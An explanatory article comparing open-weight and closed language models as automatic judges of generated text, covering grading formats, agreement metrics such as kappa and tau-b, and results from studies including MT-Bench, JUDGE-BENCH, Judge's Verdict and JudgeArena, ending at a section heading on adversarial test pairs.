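# Open and closed language models as judges of generated text

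## How language models grade text, and what open and closed mean

A language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. The best-known ones, such as OpenAI's GPT-4, answer questions and carry out written instructions. Their writing is difficult to grade because a travel post or a summary can have many good versions. Older automatic measures such as BLEU and ROUGE count the words that a text shares with a reference text, so good answers that use different words get lower scores. People can grade such text well enough, but it takes time and money. Since 2023 many researchers and companies have used another language model instead. This practice is usually called "LLM-as-a-judge" (LLM stands for large language model), and the model that does the grading is the judge.

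In the early years, the judge was usually a closed model, which users can reach only through its developer's service. Open models, which anyone can download, did worse as judges, especially at deciding whether a response had followed its instruction. The apparent size of that gap depends a lot on the judge's task and how researchers score its judgments.

### What a judge receives and returns

Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge*, define the practice very generally: the evaluation is whatever the model generates when it receives the item to grade combined with a context. The context is mostly a prompt, the written text that sets the task. A short grading prompt might run like this:

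> Below are an instruction and a response to it.
> Instruction: Describe this kettle for a shop website in at most 50 words. Do not mention the price.
> Response: A quiet 1.7-litre steel kettle that switches itself off. Now only £29.
> For each requirement, answer "yes" if the response meets it and "no" if it does not. (1) At most 50 words. (2) No mention of the price.
> Write only the two answers, separated by a comma.

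The right output is "yes, no". Anyone who wants to grade something else, such as the tone of the description, only has to rewrite the prompt.

Many grading prompts include more than this. *Prometheus* (Kim, Shin and colleagues, 2023) gave its judge the instruction, the response, a rubric and a reference answer. A rubric is the set of written criteria that the judge must apply, and this one described what a response needed to earn each score from 1 to 5. The reference answer was an example that deserved a 5. The judge wrote an explanation before giving the score.

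Giving the judge a reference answer can make it much less likely to accept wrong answers. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 graded pairs of answers to ten mathematics questions, with each pair shown in both orders. It accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 gradings with the ordinary prompt, and in 3 of 20 when the prompt also included a solution that GPT-4 had written in a separate attempt at the question. So GPT-4 could often solve a problem but still be misled by a wrong answer when grading.

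### The main formats

In single-answer grading, the judge reads one response and returns a score, commonly on a scale of 1 to 5 or 1 to 10. Adding a new model takes little extra work, because the judge grades only that model's responses. Zheng and colleagues note that a score can miss a small difference between two good answers, and that absolute scores probably shift more than comparisons do when the judge is replaced.

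In pairwise comparison, the judge reads two responses to the same instruction and says which is better, often with a tie as a third option. The number of pairs grows quickly with the number of models (20 models make 190 pairs for every question), so most benchmarks, meaning standard test sets, compare each model with one fixed baseline instead. The format also introduces position bias, a tendency to favour a response because of where it appears in the prompt. The common remedy is to run each comparison twice, reversing the order the second time. Zheng and colleagues counted a win only when the same response won both times, and otherwise recorded a tie.

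A checklist breaks the question up. It is a rubric of yes-or-no items, and when the subject is instruction following each item is one constraint, a single checkable requirement such as a word limit or a tone. Wen, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *IF-RewardBench*, score a response as the share of its constraints that the judge marks as followed:

r = (j₁ + j₂ + … + jₙ) / n

Here n is the number of constraints and each j is 1 for "followed" and 0 for "violated". The kettle description scores 0.5. Instructions in their collection average 5.4 constraints.

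Ranking means putting several responses in order of quality. Developers need rankings when they train a model on its own attempts, because some training methods reward each attempt according to how it compares with the others. A ranking seldom comes from a single prompt. Wen and colleagues derive it either from the checklist scores or from comparisons of all possible pairs, which they convert into Elo ratings, the system used in chess. They count one response as better than another only if it follows every constraint that the other follows and at least one more. If one response breaks only the word limit and another breaks only the rule about price, both score 0.5, but neither counts as better because nothing in the instruction settles which violation is worse.

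### How GPT-4 became the default

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and Zheng and colleagues had tested by June whether it could stand in for human graders. They wrote MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions in eight categories such as writing, mathematics and roleplay, and collected about 3,000 votes on pairs of answers from 58 people, mostly graduate students. On first-part questions, GPT-4 agreed with these people 85% of the time, while the people agreed with each other 81% of the time. This result made GPT-4's reputation as a judge, but it leaves out ties, and a GPT-4 verdict that changed with the order of the answers counted as a tie. The 85% is therefore based on 859 of 1,343 votes. With ties included, agreement was 66% for GPT-4 and 63% among people.

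Other closed models agreed with people nearly as often as GPT-4 did when they gave a clear answer. On a second set of votes, from the public website Chatbot Arena, where visitors compare two anonymous models, GPT-4 agreed with people on 87% of untied votes, Claude on 84% and GPT-3.5 on 83%. GPT-4 stood out by giving clear answers more often. In a deliberately hard test with two very similar answers, it gave the same verdict in both orders in 65% of cases, against 46% for GPT-3.5 and 24% for Claude.

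Public leaderboards adopted the method almost immediately. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Week 8* (2023), a post from the group that ran Chatbot Arena, listed GPT-4-graded MT-Bench scores beside ratings from human votes. AlpacaEval, another 2023 benchmark, reports how often a strong model such as GPT-4 prefers a model's output to a reference model's. According to *RainbowPO* (2024), a paper on training methods that uses AlpacaEval, the benchmark's makers checked the automatic grader against 20,000 human annotations. Developers could raise their models' scores by making outputs longer, so AlpacaEval later added a correction for length. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) reports that the correction raised the benchmark's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98.

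*From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) introduced Arena-Hard, which kept the same arrangement but used 500 harder prompts that users had typed into Chatbot Arena. GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of GPT-4, compares each response with a baseline response on a five-point scale. It judges each pair in both orders, which makes 1,000 judgments per model. Evaluating a model cost about $20, compared with $10 for MT-Bench or AlpacaEval.

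In October 2023 Kim, Shin and colleagues were already calling a strong closed model such as GPT-4 the "de facto standard" for grading long responses. *JudgeArena* (Lushtaku, Kargi and colleagues, 2026) lists the original default judges of MT-Bench, AlpacaEval and the first Arena-Hard, and all of them are versions of GPT-4. These defaults helped to keep GPT-4 the standard, because anyone who wanted a score comparable with the published ones had to pay for the same judge.

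### Why researchers wanted open replacements

Cost was the first complaint. Kim and colleagues estimated that grading sixteen models on 1,000 test items with GPT-4 could cost more than $2,000. That is a real obstacle for a university group that grades models every week during training, but much less of one for someone who runs Arena-Hard once. The argument has also weakened since, because an open judge can be the cheapest choice or one of the most expensive. For 1,000 gradings in 2026, Lushtaku and colleagues report prices of $0.25 for the downloadable Gemma 4 31B, $0.36 for the small closed model GPT-5.4 nano, and $4.16 for Qwen3.5 122B, which is also downloadable.

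The other reasons have held up better. A developer can retire a closed model or change it without telling users, which makes experiments that depended on the old version impossible to repeat. Outsiders cannot inspect its training data, so they are unlikely to find out why it favours some answers. Kim and colleagues also worry about neutrality, because a company that sells models then controls the judge that ranks them. *PandaLM* (2023), which introduced one of the first open models trained specifically to grade, also gives data privacy as a reason. A hospital or law firm may not be free to send its documents to an outside service. But privacy depends on where the judge runs. Lushtaku and colleagues ran most of their downloadable judges through a hosting company, which means sending the text to an outside service, as with a closed model.

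### Open-weight, fully open and closed

A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has them can run the model. An open-weight model has weights that anyone can download, whether or not its developer has published the training data and code. A fully open model comes with the data and code as well. A closed model, such as GPT-4 or Gemini, is available only through its developer's service.

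Many papers call any downloadable model "open-source". Wen and colleagues, for example, use the term for DeepSeek-V3.2 and Llama 3.3, whose developers have not released their full training data. Lushtaku and colleagues use a stricter standard. Among the models they rank, they count Olmo 3, Apertus, SmolLM3 and EuroLLM as fully open, and Qwen3.5 as only open-weight. None of the judges they tested was fully open by that standard, and findings about "open-source judges" are nearly always about judges that are only open-weight.

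Licences can also make a model harder to classify. Some studies classify Mistral Large as proprietary, which is correct for the February 2024 version because the French company Mistral offered it only as a service. In July 2024 Mistral published the weights of Mistral Large 2, under a licence that allowed research and non-commercial use but required a separate agreement for commercial use. A company could reasonably regard that model as proprietary, but a university could download it, keep a copy and rerun the same grading years later. Access to the weights matters more than the commercial terms when others want to repeat an evaluation, so Mistral Large 2 belongs with the open-weight models.

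### Two meanings of the instruction-following gap

A claim that open judges are "worse at following instructions" can mean either that they are worse at following the grading prompt or that they are worse at judging whether a response followed the instructions it was given.

In the kettle example, a judge that returns "yes, yes" has missed the price. It followed its grading prompt but gave a wrong verdict. This is a failure of instruction-following judging, the task of deciding whether a response followed its instruction. Another judge might return "The description is short, but it does give the price, so I would mark it down." It identified the violation but did not follow the grading prompt, which called for two words and a comma. This is a failure of compliance with grading instructions, and a program that collects thousands of verdicts may be unable to read the answer.

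In the standard MT-Bench prompt for pairwise comparison, Zheng and colleagues told the judge to choose the assistant that "follows the user's instructions" and answers the question better, and then to give its verdict as a single letter inside double square brackets. When they tried Vicuna-13B, an open-weight model of the time, between 22.5% and 78.8% of its outputs had the wrong format, depending on the prompt. It tended to name the better answer in a sentence instead of giving the bracketed letter. GPT-4 made no format errors in the same test.

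Format is the most visible part of compliance, but not the only part. The same prompt told the judge not to let the order of the answers influence its decision, yet GPT-4, which made no formatting errors, did not keep the same verdict in 35% of the hard cases when the order changed. A judge can also use the wrong scale, or reward elegance when the rubric covers only accuracy.

The two failures need different fixes, but a single accuracy figure may not show which one occurred. If researchers count every unreadable output as an error, a model that judges text well but formats its answers poorly looks like a bad judge. In *Prometheus 2*, Kim, Suk and colleagues (2024) avoided this by rerunning models that had no grading-specific training until they produced a readable score, though they acknowledged that nobody could do this in practice. Rerunning makes the comparison a fairer test of judgment,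 but it also removes from the results a weakness that real users would soon encounter.

### How researchers measure a judge

Meta-evaluation means testing a judge against trusted labels, usually from people. The simplest measure is accuracy, the share of verdicts that match the labels. How good an accuracy score is depends on what guessing would achieve, which is 50% for a choice between two responses and 33% when a tie is a third option.

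Accuracy misleads when one label is much more common than the other, and in instruction following that is the normal situation. In IF-RewardBench, 74.6% of the labels are "followed". Balanced accuracy deals with this by computing the share of correct verdicts separately for each true label and then taking the average. F1 looks at one label at a time. For "violated", precision is the share of the judge's "violated" verdicts that are right, and recall is the share of real violations that the judge finds. F1 combines them:

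F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

These measures can diverge widely. In an invented example, 75 of 100 constraints are followed and 25 are violated. One judge reports 10 violations, 8 of which are real. A second judge answers "followed" every time.

| Measure | Judge that reports 10 violations, 8 of them real | Judge that always answers "followed" |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 81% | 75% |
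| Balanced accuracy | 65% | 50% |
| F1 for "followed" | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| F1 for "violated" | 0.46 | 0 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.37 | 0 |

The two judges have almost equal F1 scores for "followed", though the second does no judging. The F1 score for "violated" distinguishes them, and it is the first score to look at in any study of checklists.

Cohen's kappa, in the last row, is agreement between two raters corrected for chance:

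κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected if each rater assigned labels at random but used each label as often as before. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. With two equally common labels, pₑ is 0.5, so a judge that agrees with people 85% of the time has a kappa of (0.85 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.70. If 85% of the human labels are "yes" and the judge always outputs "yes", it also agrees with people 85% of the time, but pₑ is 0.85 too, so kappa is 0.

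Correcting for chance agreement lowers human graders' scores just as much. Two annotators working independently for Wen and colleagues gave the same label 92% of the time, but their kappa was only 0.67. These figures imply that chance alone would have produced agreement on about three quarters of the labels. Agreement of 90% on similar material is therefore much less impressive than it sounds, whether the judge is a model or a person.

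For rankings the usual measure is Kendall's tau-b, which runs from −1 for a reversed order to 1 for the same order. It takes every pair of items and checks whether the two rankings agree about which is higher:

τ_b = (C − D) / √((C + D + T₁)(C + D + T₂))

C is the number of pairs in the same order in both rankings, and D is the number in opposite order. T₁ counts the pairs tied only in the first ranking, and T₂ those tied only in the second. Suppose a judge scores four responses, listed from best to worst in the true ranking, as 0.8, 1.0, 0.6 and 0.6. Four of the six pairs are in the right order, the first two responses are reversed, and the last two are tied. Tau-b is (4 − 1) / √(5 × 6), or about 0.55. Checklist scores produce many ties, since a response to an instruction with five constraints can get only six different scores. A measure that ignored ties would make a judge that gives everything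 the same score look better than it is.

Two other correlations are common. Studies of 1-to-5 grading often use Pearson's, which compares scores directly. Benchmark makers use Spearman's, which compares ranks, to show that their ranking of models resembles the one from human votes. Agreement on rankings is much easier to reach than agreement on single verdicts, because errors partly cancel out over hundreds of questions. For the Gemma 4 31B judge, Lushtaku and colleagues report a kappa of 0.17 with people on individual comparisons and a Spearman correlation of 0.72 with the human ranking of 20 models, though the correlation is uncertain (95% interval 0.36 to 0.91). A judge like this may be good enough to rank models roughly but still be poor at telling which of two responses is better.

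## How closely open and closed judges agree with people

The most direct way to compare open and closed judges is to give them the same human-labelled items and count how often each judge agrees with the human label. Since 2024, the larger open-weight models have usually agreed with people almost as often as closed models in such studies, while small ones have often done much worse. A close result may mean that the judges are about equally good, or that the human labels are too inconsistent to reveal a difference.

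### Short factual answers and open-ended preferences

In *Judging the Judges*, Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) chose a task on which people rarely disagree. Nine models answered 400 questions from TriviaQA, a collection of quiz questions with lists of accepted answers. Each judge compared the models' answers with the accepted ones and labelled each "correct" or "incorrect". Three people graded a sample of 1,200 answers, and on average each matched the majority verdict 98.5% of the time.

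The study measures agreement with Scott's pi, which is similar to Cohen's kappa but computes chance agreement from how often the two raters use each label on average. Llama 3 70B and Llama 3.1 70B (70B means 70 billion parameters) both scored 0.88, and GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.87. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.77 and Mistral 7B only 0.66. Size did not fully explain the scores, since the older Llama 2 70B scored 0.69. People scored 0.96 against their own majority verdict, so even the best models were clearly worse than people at a fairly simple task.

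Percent agreement alone would have hidden most of this. Llama 3 8B agreed with the human labels well over 80% of the time, but its pi was 0.59.

The large open judges also made slightly different mistakes from GPT-4 Turbo. GPT-4 Turbo rejected 34% of incomplete answers, while Llama 3 70B rejected 23%. An answer counted as incomplete if, for example, it listed the five Tudor monarchs but gave "Edward" and "Mary" without their numbers. Thakur and colleagues also estimated how lenient each judge was, assuming that a judge reaches the right verdict with some fixed probability and otherwise guesses. They estimated that, when guessing, GPT-4 Turbo chose "correct" 69% of the time, compared with 82% for Llama 3.1 70B and 90% for Llama 3 70B. Two judges with nearly the same pi can therefore give a model different scores.

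A much weaker judge would have been enough just to rank the nine models. Mistral 7B put the models in almost the same order as people did, with a Spearman correlation of 0.98. A simple program that searched each response for an accepted answer reached 0.99.

The difference between open and closed judges is less clear-cut for open-ended answers. The survey that supplied the earlier definition of LLM-as-a-judge also tested judges on 2,553 pairs of responses with human preferences. The judges saw each pair in both orders and could call a tie. GPT-4 Turbo, a closed model, agreed with the human verdict 61.5% of the time, compared with 56.5% for Qwen2.5 7B, 56.3% for Mixtral 8x7B and 55.4% for Mistral 7B, which are all open. GPT-3.5 Turbo, also closed, scored lower than all three open models, at 54.7%.

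DeepSeek-R1, a much larger open-weight model that reasons at length before answering, reached only 56.5%. Nearly half of its gap to GPT-4 Turbo came from pairs that people had called a tie. It recognised 18% of those ties, compared with 30% for GPT-4 Turbo. On pairs where people picked a winner, DeepSeek-R1 agreed with them about 65% of the time and GPT-4 Turbo about 69%. A study that drops ties would therefore report a smaller gap between the two judges.

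Mistral 7B was far behind GPT-4 Turbo on quiz answers but only six percentage points behind on these preferences. The two gaps are not strictly comparable because the measures differ. Noisier preference labels are a more likely explanation for the smaller gap than a weak judge catching up on a harder task.

### Twenty tasks with human labels

Most comparisons use one or two kinds of text. In *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024) collected 20 datasets with existing human labels, totalling more than 70,000 items. Their collection, JUDGE-BENCH, includes translation, summaries, dialogue, reasoning, grammar and safety. Two of the eleven models they tested, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash, were closed. Where possible, they gave each model the original human annotators' instructions and asked it to output only a label or score. They replaced unusable outputs with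 random ones, which lowers the scores of models that often refuse to answer or ignore the format.

The table gives averages for the six models that nearly always produced a usable answer. Kappa measures agreement on items with category labels, such as "toxic" or "not toxic", and Spearman's correlation measures it on items that people scored on a scale.

| Judge | Access | Mean kappa, category labels | Mean correlation, graded labels |
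|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Closed | 0.28 | 0.50 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Open-weight | 0.28 | 0.43 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | Open-weight | 0.24 | 0.44 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | Closed | 0.22 | 0.43 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Open-weight | 0.21 | 0.38 |
| Command R+ | Open-weight | 0.10 | 0.30 |

GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B tie on category labels, but their averages combine very different results. On QAGS, which asks whether a summary is consistent with its source article, GPT-4o had a kappa of 0.72 and Llama 3.1 70B 0.70. A single person compared with the pooled human labels scored about 0.74. On DICES, which asks whether a chatbot's reply is safe, both models had kappas below zero, which is worse than chance. DICES supplies three of the 17 rows in the category average. Without them, GPT-4o averages 0.39 and Llama 3.1 70B 0.37, so the two models remain close.

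GPT-4o agrees with people more closely than Llama 3.1 70B on graded labels overall, but about three quarters of its advantage comes from four of the 15 datasets, two on translation and two on dialogue. For English-to-German translations from 2020, GPT-4o's correlation with people was 0.63 and Llama's was 0.37. On SummEval, a set of news summaries, GPT-4o's correlation was 0.35, Llama's was 0.44 and Mixtral 8x22B's was 0.54. Researchers could therefore reasonably choose different judges for translations and summaries.

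Only one of the 20 datasets, LLMBar, is directly about instruction following. It contains pairs of responses in which one follows the instruction and the other does not. The bad response is an ordinary failure in the "natural" part of the dataset and is designed to appeal to an LLM judge in the "adversarial" part.

| Judge | Access | Kappa, natural pairs | Kappa, adversarial pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
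| GPT-4o | Closed | 0.84 | 0.58 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Open-weight | 0.80 | 0.46 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | Closed | 0.79 | 0.29 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | Open-weight | 0.72 | 0.20 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Open-weight | 0.57 | −0.18 |
| Mistral 7B | Open-weight | 0.30 | −0.20 |

The gap between GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B grows from 0.04 on natural pairs to 0.12 on adversarial ones, and Mixtral 8x22B falls much further behind. The two smallest models chose the bad response more than half the time. So the small average gap in JUDGE-BENCH understates the difference on the kind of judgment for which open models had a poor reputation. Whether a model is open or closed doesn't fully explain the difference, because Llama 3.1 70B easily beat Gemini 1.5 Flash.

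Bavaresco and colleagues also reran nine of the models with a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning. On the adversarial pairs, Llama 3.1 70B rose from 0.46 to 0.92 and overtook GPT-4o, which rose from 0.58 to 0.67, while the smaller open models stayed below zero. Llama's jump is so large, and puts it so far above its 0.86 on the natural pairs, that it needs replication before anyone relies on it. Across the whole collection, the prompt helped on some tasks and hurt on others.

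On graded items, all eleven models correlated better with labels from non-experts than with labels from experts. The researchers speculate that both non-experts and language models rely more than experts do on surface features of a text. If so, a judge can score well against votes from the general public partly because it has the same weaknesses as the voters.

### Answers graded against a reference

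In October 2025, Han, Titericz and colleagues at the chip company NVIDIA published *Judge's Verdict*, a much larger comparison of 54 judges, 43 open and 11 closed. The judges graded 1,994 answers to factual questions, most of them from systems that look up documents before answering. Topics ranged from general knowledge to technical support and company reports. Each judge saw the question, the answer and a correct reference answer, and decided whether the answer matched the reference fully, partly or not at all. It did this twice, with the order of the answer and the reference swapped, and the researchers averaged the results. Because the study only tested checking facts against a reference, it doesn't show whether a judge can tell that a response broke a word limit or ignored a requested tone.

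Three trained annotators judged every answer, and the average kappa between them was 0.801. Several open models agreed with the annotators slightly more than the annotators agreed with each other.

| Judge | Access | Mean kappa with the three annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x22B | Open-weight | 0.813 |
| Gemma 3 27B | Open-weight | 0.812 |
| Llama 3 70B | Open-weight | 0.811 |
| GPT-4.5 | Closed | 0.806 |
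| GPT-4.1 | Closed | 0.792 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Closed | 0.768 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Open-weight | 0.730 |
| GPT-4o | Closed | 0.728 |
| GPT-5 Chat | Closed | 0.720 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Open-weight | 0.532 |

To enter the top tier, a judge needed a correlation of at least 0.80 with the average human score and a kappa no more than one standard deviation below the human level. Of the 54 judges, 27 qualified: 22 of the 43 open ones and 5 of the 11 closed ones. Those proportions are nearly the same, so whether a judge's weights were open barely predicted its quality on this task. The very smallest models failed, including Llama 3.2 1B, which had a kappa of 0.005.

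The exact order at the top deserves little weight because only 0.007 separates Mixtral 8x22B from GPT-4.5, and the human standard deviation comes from three annotators. Han and colleagues use the term "super-consistent" for the four judges more than one standard deviation above the human level. They acknowledge that these results could reflect better judgment or a tendency to ignore subtleties on which people reasonably disagree.

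The choice of answers may have helped some judges too. All the graded answers came from open models, including Mixtral 8x22B, the top judge. A judge may favour its own writing, though a reference answer limits this. Gemma 3 27B and GPT-4.5 had written none of the answers and scored almost the same, so favouritism is unlikely to explain the overall result. The study doesn't show how well the judges would have graded answers from closed models.

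GPT-5 Chat ranks just below Llama 3.1 8B, which is more puzzling because the newer and much more capable model is unlikely to be worse at comparing two short answers. A judge can agree less with annotators simply because it is stricter, for example if it gives partial credit where they gave full credit. In an illustration from the paper, a judge that scores everything 0.3 points too low has a correlation of 0.95 with people but a kappa of 0.45.

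*Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs* (2026) reports a clearer case of strictness. Six judges checked translations of plain-language requirements into formal logic, and the researchers compared a sample of the verdicts with a human audit. A Llama model agreed with people most, while the newest and strongest closed models agreed least because they marked down faithful paraphrases that people accepted. Telling a judge how strict to be may easily correct this, but a new prompt alone is not enough for a judge that cannot recognise a wrong answer.

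A judge's high score on one task also doesn't reliably predict its score on another. Gemma 3 27B was among the best judges of factual answers, but its kappa was near zero or negative in *Do LLMs Judge Distantly Supervised Named Entity Labels Well?* (2026), where judges checked automatic labels on the names in a sentence. GPT-5 reached 0.62 on that task, close to the 0.66 between human annotators. In *OSReward* (2026), where judges decide whether an AI agent completed a task on a computer, the best open-weight models came just behind the best closed ones. Closed judges had a higher average mainly because the open group included many small models. Averages for the two groups often have this problem because developers release far more small open models than small closed ones.

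### A search for better open judges

Besides the underlying model, a judge's prompt, its output format and the number of times it evaluates each pair all affect its verdicts, and early studies often changed several of these at once. Salinas, Swelam and Hutter (2025), in *Tuning LLM Judge Design Decisions for 1/1000 of the Cost*, searched the combinations systematically. They used seven open-weight models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 families and 80 prompts. The prompts varied in the form of the verdict (such as a letter, a five-point preference or a pair of scores) and in whether the judge first had to answer the question, explain its verdict or state its confidence. With four randomness settings and the option of showing each pair in one order or both, this made 4,480 configurations.

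Testing every configuration on every human-labelled comparison would have been expensive, so the search ran in three rounds. All the configurations judged one ninth of the comparisons, the best third then judged one third of them, and the best ninth of the original group judged the full set. With N configurations and P comparisons, each round takes N × P / 9 judgments, so the whole search takes a third of the N × P judgments needed to test everything. Measuring agreement on individual comparisons instead of on rankings of models saved even more. Salinas and colleagues put the cost of their search at about $2,000, compared with about $2 million for checking the same number of judges by their rankings, the method used for AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard.

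They justified this choice with an experiment on Qwen2.5 models of different sizes, all given the same prompt. Agreement with people rose steadily from 36% for the 0.5B model to 45% for 7B, 48% for 32B and 50% for 72B. These percentages are better than they look because people could call a tie, but judges smaller than 7B did no better than a rule that always picks the longer response. The rank correlation was 0.90 for the 32B model and 0.88 for the 72B model, with standard deviations of 0.05 and 0.07. The same 6,500 judgments were therefore enough to separate the two largest judges by their agreement on individual comparisons, but not by rank correlation.

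The best configurations, all of which used open-weight models, outperformed earlier judges on several sets of real comparisons. This is good evidence that a carefully tuned open judge can be competitive. It is weaker evidence about how open and closed models themselves compare, because the search included no closed models. When a tuned open judge beats a closed judge that uses its original prompt, the advantage could come from the model, the prompt or both.

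### The JudgeArena comparison

JudgeArena, the 2026 software library from Lushtaku and colleagues, builds on that search and removes part of the problem by giving open and closed models the same tuned prompt. The prompt asks the judge to score both responses from 0 to 10. A formula then turns the two scores into the probability that response B is better:

P(B better than A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.3 × (score of B − score of A)))

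Equal scores give a probability of 0.5. Scores of 8 for B and 5 for A give about 0.71, and scores of 10 and 0 give 0.95. The factor of 0.3 controls how far a given difference in scores moves the probability from 0.5. A larger factor would bring the probability for 8 against 5 closer to 1.

The test used a sample of 2,000 Chatbot Arena votes on English prompts, with 100 prompts for each of the 20 models that had the most comparisons.

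| Judge | Access | Kappa with votes (95% interval) | Cost per 1,000 judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | Open-weight | 0.17 (0.14–0.20) | $0.25 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | Closed | 0.17 (0.13–0.20) | $0.47 |
| Qwen3.5 122B | Open-weight | 0.15 (0.12–0.18) | $4.16 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | Open-weight | 0.14 (0.11–0.17) | $4.07 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Open-weight | 0.13 (0.10–0.16) | $0.44 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | Open-weight | 0.12 (0.09–0.15) | $0.43 |
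| GPT-5.4 nano | Closed | 0.11 (0.08–0.14) | $0.36 |

Gemma 4 31B ties with Gemini 3.1 Flash at about half the price. It is probably a better judge than GPT-5.4 nano, since their intervals only just touch. Most of the other differences are too small to interpret. All the judges graded the same votes, so testing each pair directly could detect smaller differences than comparing their separate intervals, but the paper does not report such a test.

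Gemini 3.1 Flash and GPT-5.4 nano are both small, cheap models, and the comparison leaves out their developers' larger ones. It therefore supports the claim that a good open judge can replace a cheap closed one, but it doesn't show whether the best open judge is as good as the best closed one.

The tuned prompt made little difference to agreement for Gemini 3.1 Flash or GPT-5.4 nano. Gemini had a kappa of 0.17 with the tuned prompt and 0.16 with the older Arena-Hard prompt, and GPT-5.4 nano had 0.11 with both the tuned prompt and the AlpacaEval one. The tuned prompt did cut Gemini's cost from $1.14 to $0.47 per 1,000 judgments.

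All the kappas in the table are very low. To find out how much of this was due to the judges, the researchers relabelled 200 French and English comparisons themselves, and their kappa with the original votes was only about 0.2. They write that their judges outperform this figure, but the highest kappa in their table is 0.17. The sample is too small to show whether the judges or the researchers agreed better with the votes, since with 200 items and two equally common labels, a kappa of 0.2 has a 95% margin of error of roughly 0.14. The safest reading is that both were about equally bad at predicting the original votes.

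Lushtaku and colleagues also tested three open-weight judges in other languages, using up to 200 votes for each language that had at least 100. Gemma 4 31B agreed with voters more than Qwen3.5 27B in most languages. In three languages, a judge's interval for kappa included zero, so the agreement could have been due to chance. The library supports 33 languages and excludes those three by default. Kappa may be higher in one language than another only because its voters read more carefully or asked easier questions. The comparison included no closed judge, so it provides little evidence about the size of the gap between open and closed judges outside English.

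In another experiment, Gemma 4 31B replaced the human voters. The researchers calculated Elo ratings for the 20 models twice, once from the 2,000 human votes and once from Gemma's verdicts on the same pairs. The two ratings for a model differed by 54 points on average. Under the Elo formula, a model rated 54 points above another should win about 58% of their comparisons. An error of that size can easily reverse the order of two models of similar quality, though it would rarely place a very weak model above a strong one. The error was larger when the calculation used only the winner of each pair instead of the probability from the scoring formula. A score of 10 against 1 is stronger evidence than 10 against 9, and the probabilities preserve that difference.

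### How noisy labels can hide a gap

A simple model shows how much information is lost when voters are inconsistent. Suppose that one response in each pair is really better, and that it is equally likely to be the first or the second. A voter picks it with probability h, and the judge picks it with probability a. If their mistakes are unrelated, the expected kappa between the judge and the votes is:

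κ = (2a − 1) × (2h − 1)

The second factor is 1 for perfect voters and shrinks towards 0 as they become less reliable. Two equally reliable voters would have a kappa of (2h − 1)² with each other. If that kappa is 0.2, as in the relabelling for JudgeArena, then 2h − 1 is about 0.45 and each voter picks the better response 72% of the time. Even a perfect judge would then have an expected kappa of only 0.45 with the votes.

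Differences between judges shrink by the same factor. With perfect labels, judges that are right 80% and 90% of the time have kappas of 0.60 and 0.80, but with voters like these, they have kappas of 0.27 and 0.36. A difference of three percentage points in accuracy would change kappa by less than 0.03, which is about the margin of error in the JudgeArena table. On these assumptions, Gemma 4 31B, with a kappa of 0.17, would be right about 69% of the time, and GPT-5.4 nano, with a kappa of 0.11, about 62%. That is a sizeable difference in quality, though such low kappas make both judges look almost useless.

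More votes would help, but the number needed rises quickly with noise. When noise shrinks the measured difference to 0.45 of its true size, a study needs at least five times as many items to detect it.

This calculation treats disagreement between people as error, but two visitors may want different things from the same answer, and then neither vote is wrong. *Whose Gold?* (2026) found that groups of annotators disagree a lot with each other about individual items, and that leaderboards with few models hide this. A judge's apparent quality can also depend on how researchers combine expert labels. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of medical studies, describes one judge that agreed with at least one expert on 83% of items but with the majority of experts on only 51%.

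The assumption that judges and voters make unrelated mistakes is also doubtful. If both prefer longer responses, they will agree on some pairs for a bad reason, and the judge will look better than it is. A more careful judge that ignores length would agree with voters less often, so noisy labels could put the worse judge ahead. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), which proposes a statistical test for whether a model can replace human annotators, warns that a model may pass if researchers compare it with weak annotators. It therefore asks researchers always to report how well the annotators agreed with each other.

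One way to check for the effect of noise is to separate items on which people agree from items on which they disagree. *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026) did this with five human labels per item. When the judge made a yes-or-no decision, it scored 0.76 on items where only two of the five labels matched and 0.80 where three or four did. On a finer scale, the scores were 0.34 and 0.38. As expected, the judge scored higher where more people agreed, but the difference was small and its scores there were still far from perfect.

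Noise in the human labels cannot explain every tie between open and closed judges. The labels for the quiz answers in Thakur and colleagues were almost perfectly consistent, and they were good enough to show that Mistral 7B was a weaker judge. Llama 3 70B still matched GPT-4 Turbo. That task was easy, however, because the judge was given the accepted answers. LLMBar's adversarial pairs also have a clear right answer, but the judge gets no reference answer. On those pairs, GPT-4o did better than every open model when the judges had to answer without reasoning first.

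## Tests with a fixed right answer

A test can avoid relying on inconsistent voters by using pairs in which one response is better for a reason that careful readers rarely dispute. Picking the other response is then a mistake rather than a difference in taste. These tests distinguish stronger judges from weaker ones much more sharply than preference votes do, and they provide the clearest early evidence that open models were poor at judging instruction following.

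### Pairs built to mislead a judge

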